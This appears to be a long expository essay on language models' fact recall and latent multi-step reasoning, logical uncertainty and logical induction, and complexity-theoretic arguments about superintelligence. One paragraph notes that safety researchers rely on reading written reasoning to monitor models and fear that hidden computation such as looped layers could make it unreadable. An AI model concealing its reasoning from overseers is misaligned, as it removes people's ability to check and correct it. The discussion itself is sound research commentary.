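In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model can learn a single fact and still fail to recall it when a question reverses its order. They gave existing models extra training, called fine-tuning, on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could complete such a statement from its beginning, but when asked who composed Abyssal Melodies, they were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but only 33 per cent of the time when the question gave the mother's name and asked for her famous child.

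Training explains much of this failure. A sentence that starts with Hawthorne's name trains the model to recall the title from the name, but not the name from the title. The failure disappeared when the statement was in the prompt.

To control what their models could learn, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small ones from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. With one biography per person, a model could memorise them all word for word, but after training on questions about half the people, it correctly answered only about 10 per cent of questions about the other half. When each person had several biographies, giving the same facts in different words and a different order, the figure rose to about 97 per cent.

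A model that could give someone's birth month had trouble saying whether the month was an even number. It needed about 10,000 training questions to reach 75 per cent accuracy, when guessing would get 50. Writing down the month first solved the problem. When given the details and asked for the person, the model almost never answered correctly.

The models failed to combine facts even though they had enough room to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model can hold about two bits of fact per parameter if each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if each appears 100 times. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A birthday within a 200-year span is one of about 73,000 dates, which takes roughly 16 bits, or eight parameters at the higher rate. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li thought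 was more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues measured how much random data models could memorise and got about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, found a similar gap between reciting a fact and using it. They fine-tuned ten open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 500 invented facts, such as "Film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to producer Helen and actor Blake." The models reproduced the rest of such a sentence word for word 76 to 87 per cent of the time. But they gave the exact answer to only 10 to 24 per cent of questions about who played which role, and practice with the question format raised this to no more than 31 per cent. The reversal problem may explain some of the failure, because the training always supplied the words up to the first verb,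 so no model had to produce "Paxton".

### Russ, Hay and the city of Showing

Balesni and colleagues used invented facts to test two-step reasoning. They made up 693 sets of names in which, for example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Then they fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training also included a question that combined the two facts, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. For the other 243, they saved that question for the test.

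The models learned the separate facts almost perfectly, and they could usually combine them correctly when allowed to write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

The researchers then checked whether the facts were stored in layers in the wrong order. They trained the marriages into a model's lower layers and the birthplaces into its higher ones, so that it could look up the spouse first and then the birthplace. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. They also trained a layer directly to represent the spouse partway through the question, which worked for the sets in the training data but failed for new ones.

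Their best guess was a mismatch between two uses of the same name. The fact about Russ trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while the fact about Showing trains it to start from "Hay" as an input. The numbers that make a model write "Hay" may not work for looking up facts about Hay. Once the model has written the name, it can read it as an input.

This guess does not explain everything Balesni and colleagues found. Models could join two facts without writing out any steps if both had been in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also sometimes join a new fact to an old one. For example, the researchers taught a model that someone called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen likes the programming language Scala best, then asked who created her favourite language. On such questions, the model recalled over 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones,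 and correctly answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions. So it joined roughly a third of the pairs in which it could recall both facts. The mismatch should have got in the way here too, and the researchers found the success surprising.

When the names in a question are invented, a right answer is strong evidence that the model combined the facts, because it can't have seen the answer before. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that models lack this ability, since researchers who stopped after the first experiment might have wrongly concluded that models can't combine facts at all without writing out the steps.

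Tests with real facts can instead overstate a model's ability to combine them, since many web pages mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together and a model may have learned that link directly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts 80 per cent of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5 per cent of the time when it was a year, as in a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

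### How far the failure has shrunk

Newer models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tests them with questions built from real facts that seldom appear together. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
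|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four steps, every model scored at or near chance. Missing knowledge was not the reason, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7 per cent of the single facts right, and 96.8 per cent of the chains when it could reason in writing.

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers add no information relevant to the question, but they give the model more places in the text at which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 46 per cent on two-step questions and 18 per cent on three-step questions. Gemini's reasoning also cannot be turned off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround. Greenblatt estimated the chance that this had seriously inflated its scores at slightly under 10 per cent.

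Models combine two facts more easily when they can look up each one without knowing the other. In January 2023 Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle by 2026 to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got this sum right in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, so the model needs the total before it can look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80 per cent of the time with the counting, and Opus 4.5 was never right.

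*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) found that three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, combined facts much better when the facts were in the prompt than when the models had to recall them. It tested the models on chains of real facts and kept only the chains in which a model knew every link. From memory, the models answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-step questions correctly, and at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more steps. When the facts were in the prompt, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, the models answered every two-step question and at least 94 per cent of three-step questions correctly. Kimi's accuracy with facts in the prompt fell to 81 per cent at four steps and 29 per cent at six.

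Models sometimes fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. The same researchers gave three models a list of links between 50 or 60 points and asked for a point exactly two links away from a given one. The models were right 9 to 40 per cent of the time, though they could almost always name a direct neighbour. This task is harder than following a chain because the model has to find a neighbour's neighbour and also check that it isn't directly linked to the starting point.

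The largest jump came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 Subramani wrote 24 questions and put each to Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, with no written reasoning. In one group of questions, the model had to work out which inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani used longer and longer descriptions of the city across these questions.

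| How the question describes the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani put Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, but the questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra completed look-up chains of up to ten steps without an error, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63 per cent. Astra's failures on Subramani's questions suggest that it can't yet chain ten obscure facts from memory.

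Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability by the time people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time when it answers immediately. That time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and is roughly estimated at 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. The Astra estimate is uncertain because the model scored nearly perfectly on so many of the tests that the researchers had to add ten imaginary harder ones and assume it would score zero on them.

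Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped layers, which means it passes its numbers through some of the same layers more than once before it writes a word. This could help with the problem of order. On a second pass, the model reaches layer 10 after layer 20, so it can look up Lennon's wife. If it made as many passes as there are facts, the order would no longer matter. Subramani thinks looping is a plausible cause of the jump, though OpenAI credited a more intelligent model. Raschka points out that looping adds hidden computation much as extra layers would, so a bigger ordinary model might improve similarly.

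Some safety researchers would have preferred the failure to last, because people can read written reasoning and check it for signs of trouble, but nobody can yet read the numbers inside a model nearly as well. Several told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until no one could follow a model's reasoning.

### When a fact changes

A model that has learned who the new president is may still fail to name the president's spouse, even if it knows whom that person married. Detkov and colleagues mention this as a known failure. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues had tested it in 2023 by editing single facts in a model's parameters, for instance to make it name a different British prime minister. With the most reliable editing method, the model gave the new fact more than 90 per cent of the time. But it correctly answered fewer than 10 per cent of the multi-step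 questions whose answers should have changed as a result, down from a little over 40 per cent before the edits.

The edited model therefore held inconsistent beliefs, if it had beliefs. It named one prime minister but gave the other's wife. If a model has memorised the name of the prime minister's wife as a separate fact, changing the prime minister doesn't change that fact. A database like Cyc avoids this in principle, because only one entry has to change and the database works out the consequences when somebody asks. A change has endless consequences, so nobody can edit them all into a model by hand.

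People often put the new fact in the prompt instead, where models combine facts more reliably, or let the model reason in writing. A model that writes down the new prime minister's name before it looks up the spouse has a good chance of being right. But its stored facts still contradict each other, and it may give the old answer whenever a question doesn't lead it to recall the new fact.

### Explaining a rhyme and then missing it

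Marina Mancoridis and colleagues described another kind of inconsistency in 2025. When they asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, it correctly said that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when they asked whether the word rhymed, it said no. They called this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

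Their study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise examples, write their own, and edit text so that it became an example or stopped being one. After a correct definition, the failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other tasks.

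The study's argument is that a teacher can test a concept with a few questions because people tend to misunderstand it in a few familiar ways, so someone who avoids them all has probably understood it. If models make mistakes that people don't, correct answers to the same questions can't support that conclusion. This argument seems right, and it applies to any exam written for people.

The numbers are less alarming than they look. On the scale for recognising examples, 1 means guessing, so a rate of 0.55 means about 28 per cent of the answers were wrong. The comparison also assumes that people who can define a concept can usually apply it. Ryle's chess player, who knows all the maxims and still plays badly, suggests that they often can't. Some tasks also need other skills. Models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so a model that miscounts the syllables in a haiku may still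 know what a haiku is.

Only one of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1, was trained to reason at length in writing. Another test had models write examples of a concept and then judge whether they fit the concept. DeepSeek-R1's judgments contradicted its own examples far less often than GPT-4o's did. This fits the two-step results, where writing out the steps removed most of the errors.

### Signs of understanding inside a model

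A perfect score on the questions about Russ and Hay would not show that a model understands marriage. The model would only have to get from one name to a second and then to a third, which it could do with meaningless symbols. A failure doesn't show a lack of understanding either. Most people who know Tesla's age at death would have to think of the number before they could name the element, and no one would conclude that they lack understanding. These tests measure which facts a model can reach under which conditions, much like Elga and Rayo's access tables. They cover one of the abilities on Hills's list, drawing a conclusion, and leave out most of the others.

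Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for evidence of understanding inside the model instead. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three levels. At the conceptual level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. At the next level, it connects separate things through facts about the world, such as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the level of principles, it has a compact method that replaces many memorised facts.

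Their main example of a concept is a pattern of activity that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It appears when text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and under many descriptions, and when the model receives a picture of the bridge. It is strongest for that bridge. When the researchers set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the pattern affects what the model writes rather than just accompanying the topic.

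The best evidence on principles comes from small networks. Some of them memorise their training examples for a long time and then, quite suddenly, start to solve new ones as well. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one such network, which had learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, was turning the numbers into angles and combining the angles. It had moved from something like Levesque's Book A to something like Book B. Networks usually become simpler inside when they make this change, which fits Wilkenfeld's view of understanding as compression. But this kind of addition is a much simpler task than explaining a house fire.

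Beckmann and Queloz accept that a model can have such methods and still rely on cruder ones elsewhere, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its shortcuts. They think it makes little sense to ask whether models understand in general, because the answer depends on which mechanism handles the task. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, similarly advises researchers who test models to say which tasks a system does reliably and under what conditions, rather than treat human-like understanding as all or nothing. For the question about "Imagine", those conditions would include whether the model could write anything before answering and whether the facts were in the prompt.

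Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reject this approach. They describe a model's output as a random walk from word to word, guided by patterns in human writing, and conclude that models have no beliefs and no picture of the world. They argue that the same process produces true and false sentences, and that more data only makes both more fluent. They are right that a model can produce a plausible sentence without checking it, and that it has never seen a face or heard a tone of voice as people do. But their description covers only how a model picks each word once it has the probabilities. The bridge pattern and the clock arithmetic are evidence about how the model computes those probabilities.

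## A superintelligence asked about Goldbach's conjecture

A superintelligence would have to compute its beliefs when it needs them, much as a language model computes the probability of each next word. In August 2010 someone made this point about superintelligence in an open thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, using Goldbach's conjecture as the example. The conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 36 is the sum of 29 and 7.

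The commenter started from an ideal mind that assigns coherent probabilities to all sentences. Coherence means, among other things, that if A follows from B, then A is at least as probable as B. If the mind were nearly certain of the axioms of mathematics, it would therefore be nearly certain of every theorem.

No physical mind can store a probability for each of infinitely many sentences, so it would need a program that takes a sentence, computes for a while and returns a probability. The commenter assumed that this program always runs in time polynomial in the sentence's length. But some short theorems have enormously long proofs, so it seemed very unlikely that the program would assign every theorem as high a probability as the axioms. It might also assign Goldbach's conjecture a high probability, and the conjecture might turn out to be false.

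People often judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone, a simpler mistake of this kind called the conjunction fallacy. The commenter admitted to accusing superintelligences of a more elaborate version of it.

### When a wrong answer is also incoherent

A prediction can usually be wrong without being incoherent. A forecaster who gives rain a 90 per cent chance breaks no law of probability if the day stays dry. Goldbach's conjecture is different, because if it is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. The Irish Times' *Goldbach's conjecture* points out that a finite search could confirm this, so the axioms would imply that the conjecture is false. A coherent mind that was 99 per cent sure of the axioms could then give the conjecture at most 1 per cent. If the conjecture has a proof from those axioms, the same mind would have to give it at least 99 per cent.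 If it is true but has no such proof, coherence alone would allow any probability.

The conjecture was still open in late 2026. Computers have checked every even number below 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that in November Levent Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle Goldbach's conjecture, though. A problem list from a workshop sponsored by the American Institute of Mathematics includes the conjecture among those that mathematicians generally consider out of reach of current methods.

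"Very likely" still seems a sensible answer. Near 4 × 10¹⁸, about one number in 43 is prime. If primes were scattered at random at that rate, an even number of this size could be written as the sum of two primes in roughly 10¹⁵ ways, and larger numbers in even more. This is not a proof, because primes are not random.

### Refusing to answer

Another commenter replied that the mind could avoid mistakes by answering only after it had proved its answer. However, it might use up all the energy it could ever reach before answering. For Goldbach's conjecture, it could search for a counterexample and a proof at the same time. The search would eventually end if the conjecture was false or provable, and otherwise it would go on forever.

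The first commenter asked how a mind that refuses to answer could update its other beliefs. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so a mind with no value for P(A) can't calculate it. Suppose a program takes an even number greater than 2, looks for two primes that add up to it, and crashes if there are none. If the mind won't give a probability for Goldbach's conjecture, it can't say how likely the program is to crash on some input, or how likely anything that relies on the program is to fail. The program's owner still has to decide whether to run it. The second commenter agreed that such a mind would be useless in practice.

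The first commenter also saw a gap in the original argument. A fast program might, by luck, rate every theorem at least as highly as the axioms. The commenter couldn't rule this out at first, and later reported finding a proof but did not give it in that exchange.

### Coherent beliefs at almost no cost

An agent doesn't need luck to be perfectly coherent about sentences built only with words like "and", "or" and "not". It can pick one row of the truth table, such as the row where every atomic sentence is false, and believe whatever is true in that row. To decide whether to believe a longer sentence, it works out the sentence's truth value from its parts, which takes about as many steps as the sentence has words.

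This agent never contradicts itself, because all its beliefs are true in the row it chose. With 140 atomic sentences, it uses one row of the truth table and ignores the other 2¹⁴⁰ − 1. It is logically omniscient in this simple language, and a basic calculator could do the computation. But regardless of the weather, it believes that there is no rain and that the dam won't break.

A less dogmatic agent could keep 1,000 random rows and give each sentence a probability equal to the share of rows in which it is true. These probabilities are coherent too. If A follows from B, then A is true in every row where B is true, so A's share is at least as large as B's.

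The difficulty starts when the agent learns a new fact and has to throw out every row in which that fact is false. If each fact removes half the remaining rows, ten facts will leave about one row, and a few more will probably leave none. The agent then has to find a new row that fits everything it has learned, which means solving a satisfiability problem.

### Fitting the evidence

A sensible mind should give a probability of zero to exactly what its evidence rules out. Meeting only half of this standard is easy. The agent with the all-false row gives zero to every contradiction, but it also gives zero to "it is raining" without any evidence against rain. An agent that gives 0.5 to everything never rules out a real possibility, but it never rules out a contradiction either.

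A mind that got both halves right could solve satisfiability. To find out whether some sentences can all be true, you would join them with "and" and ask the mind for the probability of the combined sentence before giving it any evidence. The probability would be zero if the sentences conflict and positive otherwise. If the mind always answered in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

Letting the mind be dogmatic doesn't help once it has to respond to evidence. Suppose its probabilities are coherent and it becomes certain of any evidence that could be true, but it may rule out other possibilities as it likes. You could still use it to solve a satisfiability problem with 140 atomic sentences:

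1. Give it the whole set of sentences as evidence.
2. Ask for the probability of the first atomic sentence. If it is above zero, mark that sentence true, and otherwise mark it false.
3. Ask for the probability that the second atomic sentence is true and your first mark is right. Mark the second sentence in the same way, and continue until you have marked all 140.
4. Check whether the row you have marked makes the evidence true.

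If the evidence can be true, the mind is certain of it and gives your finished row a probability above zero, so the row must make the evidence true. If the evidence is contradictory, no row can pass the check. The mind needs to answer only 140 questions, so if it could answer them all quickly in every case, P would equal NP.

This argument depends on an unproved conjecture and is about the hardest cases, so a superintelligence might still fit its beliefs to most of the evidence it meets.

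### No program can rate all of arithmetic correctly

A stricter limit holds whether or not P equals NP, and however long the mind thinks before it answers. If the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, no program can give a probability above one half to every theorem and below one half to every sentence whose denial is a theorem.

Suppose there were such a program, called Rater. A programmer could put a copy of Rater inside another program, called Flip, that works as follows:

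1. Run Rater on the sentence "Flip prints 1".
2. If the result is above one half, print 0.
3. Otherwise, print 1.

Flip can refer to itself because there is a standard way to write a program that uses its own code. Rater always finishes, so Flip does too, and writing out each step of Flip's run would prove what it prints. If Rater rates "Flip prints 1" above one half, Flip prints 0. The sentence is then refutable and should have been rated below one half. If the rating is one half or less, Flip prints 1, so the sentence is a theorem and should have been rated higher. Rater is wrong either way, so no program can do what Rater is supposed to do. In logicians' terms, no computable set separates the theorems from the refutable sentences.

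The commenter's conclusion was right, and luck doesn't change it. A coherent mind that was more than half sure of the axioms would rate every theorem above one half and every refutable sentence below it, as Rater was supposed to. No program can do this, even with unlimited time, and neither could Cherniak's creature with the resources of a galaxy.

In fact, a program with coherent probabilities must give the axioms probability zero. Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory of adding and multiplying, has seven axioms. If a program gave those seven together any probability above zero, someone could divide P(A and the axioms) by P(the axioms) for each sentence A. The result would be 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence, which is again impossible.

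A mind can still be coherent about sentences with "all" and "some" if it gives up arithmetic. For example, it could believe that exactly one thing exists and check every such sentence against that one thing. It would never contradict itself, but it would have to believe that 0 and 1 are the same number.

This argument doesn't prove that a superintelligence would be wrong about Goldbach's conjecture. "Flip prints 1" is an artificial sentence, and a superintelligence could make mistakes about sentences like it while being right about every conjecture mathematicians care about. The superintelligence's designers could correct its answer about Flip, but someone could then build a new Flip from the corrected program.

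### A market in mathematical claims

If a mind that trusts arithmetic can't be fully coherent, it would help to know which incoherent minds still reason well. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a standard for judging this, based on a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the share's price is the mind's probability for the sentence, and the mind has to buy or sell at that price.

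"Logical Induction" adapts an argument for coherence that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. Incoherent prices allow a Dutch book, which is a set of trades that loses money for whoever offers those prices, whatever happens. In one of the paper's examples, "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents and "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents. A trader can buy both for 95 cents and is certain to receive $1.

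In the same example, a share of Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A sceptical trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one of Goldbach's conjecture, paying a net $2.47. She will make $1.53 if the conjecture is false, but only 53 cents if it is true. Her profit on the simple arithmetic is certain, but selling the Goldbach share is a gamble unless she knows whether the conjecture is true.

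A bounded agent can't meet the standard in de Finetti's version of the argument. A bookie can make a Dutch book against an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limited the bookies, whom they call traders, to strategies whose computing time on day n is polynomial in n. A slow process, such as a community of mathematicians publishing checked proofs, adds to the list of known theorems as the traders bet.

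A trader exploits the market if her possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but her possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, she has risked at most $5 by then, and she makes a guaranteed 50 cents on every later share.

A logical inductor is a market that no trader of this limited kind can exploit, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can run one. Each day the program combines a growing number of traders into a single trader, then looks for prices at which that trader would have almost nothing to gain. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same standard, presents it as only a partial solution.

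Sentences like the one about Flip would break this market if traders could react to the tiniest difference in price. Consider the sentence "this sentence is true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents". A trader should buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price, so she would want to trade at every price. The rules therefore require each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

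### What the market guarantees, and when

The prices in a logical inductor converge. If one kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are also coherent, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0. So the price of Goldbach's conjecture would approach $0 if the conjecture is false and $1 if it has a proof.

If the conjecture is true but has no proof from the market's axioms, its price would settle strictly between $0 and $1. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can make the price of every true claim of this form approach $1 as more numbers pass the test, while also meeting a weak coherence condition and leaving unproved sentences open.

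The coherent final prices don't conflict with the argument about Flip, because no program can compute them. A program computes each day's prices, so every day some are on the wrong side of 50 cents. In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues built, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any day, so infinitely many theorems have a price of zero. No program can determine, for every sentence, when its price has come close to the final one.

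But the market's prices can reflect a pattern long before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose a fast program writes down one theorem a day. The market's price for the nth theorem on day n will approach $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, the nth sentence could be "10 to the power of 10ⁿ is the sum of two primes". If Goldbach's conjecture is true, these sentences are all theorems, but they soon take far too long to check. Their prices on the days they are written down would still approach $1. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below, say, 90 cents, wait for the proof, and make at least 10 cents each time, forever.

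Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. For questions with no usable pattern, the market's probabilities approach the right frequency. If nobody can predict the very distant digits of π, the market eventually assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular one is a 7.

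These guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't constrain the price of any particular sentence on any particular day, such as Goldbach's conjecture tomorrow. The market may misprice the first trillion sentences in a list and still satisfy the theorem. Someone could even replace all the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the result would still count as a logical inductor.

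The program is also far too slow to use. It searches for each day's prices by trying one set after another. It works out how much each trader could lose by checking every combination of true and false sentences that fits what has been proved so far. This requires another truth table, and 140 atomic sentences would be enough to make that table too large to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues called the program "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also can't direct its computation toward a chosen question, so asking it about Goldbach's conjecture would not make it devote more computation to the conjecture.

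A superintelligence would presumably use a much better method than the market. But the market shows that a mind can be incoherent every day and still improve steadily enough that no fast strategy can profit from its mistakes forever.

### Who could take advantage

A real superintelligence would not have to trade with everyone who asked, but suppose one did, and it gave Goldbach's conjecture a 98 per cent chance of being true. If the conjecture was false, someone could sell the superintelligence as many shares as it would buy at 98 cents, each paying a dollar if the conjecture was true, and never have to pay out. She could be sure of this only if she knew a counterexample above 4 × 10¹⁸ that the superintelligence had not found. Anyone who merely suspected that the conjecture was false would be gambling at odds the superintelligence considered fair.

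Someone can therefore make a guaranteed profit from an incoherent belief only if they can find the incoherence, and a much stronger mind's errors may be too hard for a weaker one to find. The stronger mind could also learn from the offers it received. If a stranger was eager to sell it a million Goldbach shares, the stronger mind would have good reason to look at the conjecture again.

A weaker mind might still get lucky, or know more about some narrow subject. It could also profit with a copy of the stronger mind's program. Writing Flip takes no special intelligence, and running it takes only slightly longer than using the original program to rate one sentence. Whoever ran it would know whether to buy or sell "Flip prints 1" and would make at least 50 cents a share, but would need a powerful enough computer. The superintelligence could protect itself by keeping its program secret or refusing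 bets about its own answers.

Coherence alone does little to protect an agent from losing money. Nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent that believes every atomic sentence is false, because its prices are coherent. But it would charge nothing for a promise to pay $1 if it rains, so anyone who can see that it is raining could take its money. A superintelligence with a few incoherent beliefs about enormous numbers would be much harder to exploit.

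Mistakes about logic can also do harm without anyone exploiting them. If a superintelligence miscalculates how much weight a bridge can bear, the bridge may fall. People who could not find the error to profit from it would probably not find it in time to correct it either.

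## Whether hard problems rule out or cap superintelligence

A superintelligence that miscalculated how much weight a bridge can bear would not be omniscient, but it might still design better bridges than any living engineer. People who argue from hard problems to the limits of superintelligence may have any of three claims in mind:

- Nobody can build such a mind.
- People could build one, but its abilities would hit a ceiling, perhaps not far above ours.
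- It would not be omniscient.

Being a bounded agent directly implies only that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. It would run out of time or memory before it had drawn every conclusion from its beliefs, and its probabilities about arithmetic would be incoherent. Some of these limits would hold even if P equalled NP. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) cites a 1974 proof by Fischer and Rabin that any method for deciding whether certain statements about the real numbers are true takes exponentially many steps on the hardest ones.

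But Bostrom defines superintelligence only by comparison with humans. A mind could fail on all those statements and still greatly outperform us, so the other two claims need separate arguments.

### A proof about learning to behave like people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, set out to prove that nobody can build a humanlike mind in practice by training it on data. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They represent each situation as a string of n binary digits. She wants a program, no longer than some limit K, that responds to situations as a person might, and she knows that one exists.

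The standard for success is very low. If people would give only two of 100 possible responses to a situation, a program that responds at random is humanlike 2 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat chance by a non-negligible margin, and her method only has to find such a program with non-negligible probability. Non-negligible means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. If d is 2 and n is 1,000, a margin of one in a million is enough.

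Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. Their Ingenia Theorem is that the task is intractable, by which they mean NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). A fast method for it would therefore refute a standard conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a supply of examples, each of which is a string of n binary digits with a label, 0 or 1. They also have a promise that one of these statements is true:

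- Some fast program of length k or less predicts every label correctly.
- No program of length k or less predicts the labels better than a coin toss, except by a negligible margin.

The task is to find out which. It sounds easy, because the two possibilities are so far apart, but Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved in 2022 that learning problems of this kind are NP-hard. Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

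1. Treat each string as a situation and each label as a person's response, set K equal to k, and run the method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance. If no program of that length beats chance, no run can produce one. So she would have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara's result rules out unless the conjecture is false.

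Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy", which behaves unlike a person in exponentially many situations. They thought building a mind one ability at a time would not help either, because if engineers could quickly make and join all the parts, they would have a fast method for building the whole.

### What the proof assumes about the data

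The weak point of the argument is that the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out that the proof covers only methods that can learn from any source of examples a fast program could generate. Dr Ingenia needs only a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves. The sources that no method can learn from include cryptographic scrambling functions, whose designers wanted the output to look random.

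Guerzhoy tested the proof by applying it to a different task. If we replace "what a person would do" with "what the photograph shows", the same steps prove that nobody can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, although programs have labelled them well since 2012. The same steps also prove that nobody can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues argued that the real task must be even harder than Dr Ingenia's, because real engineers have messy data and limited methods. Guerzhoy replied that they had made her task easier in those ways but harder in another, because her method must cope with sources that have nothing to do with people. A problem that is hard in general can be easy when its inputs are restricted. Satisfiability, for example, is also NP-complete, but it is easy when every clause joins only two statements.

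One possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to follow algorithms, such as encoding messages with a secret key. No method can learn to predict the coded messages from the originals alone. Guerzhoy doubted that this repair would work. People can do only short calculations in their heads, and when they use paper, the examples could include their working, which would make the task easier. Nobody would call a machine unlike a human for failing to guess a stranger's secret key, either.

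Learning methods also start with assumptions, and good assumptions can make an otherwise hopeless task manageable. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were designed on the assumption that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a few years of examples, presumably because evolution has given them suitable assumptions too. Guerzhoy claimed only that van Rooij and colleagues had not proved that human behaviour is hard to learn, and did not claim to have proved that it is easy.

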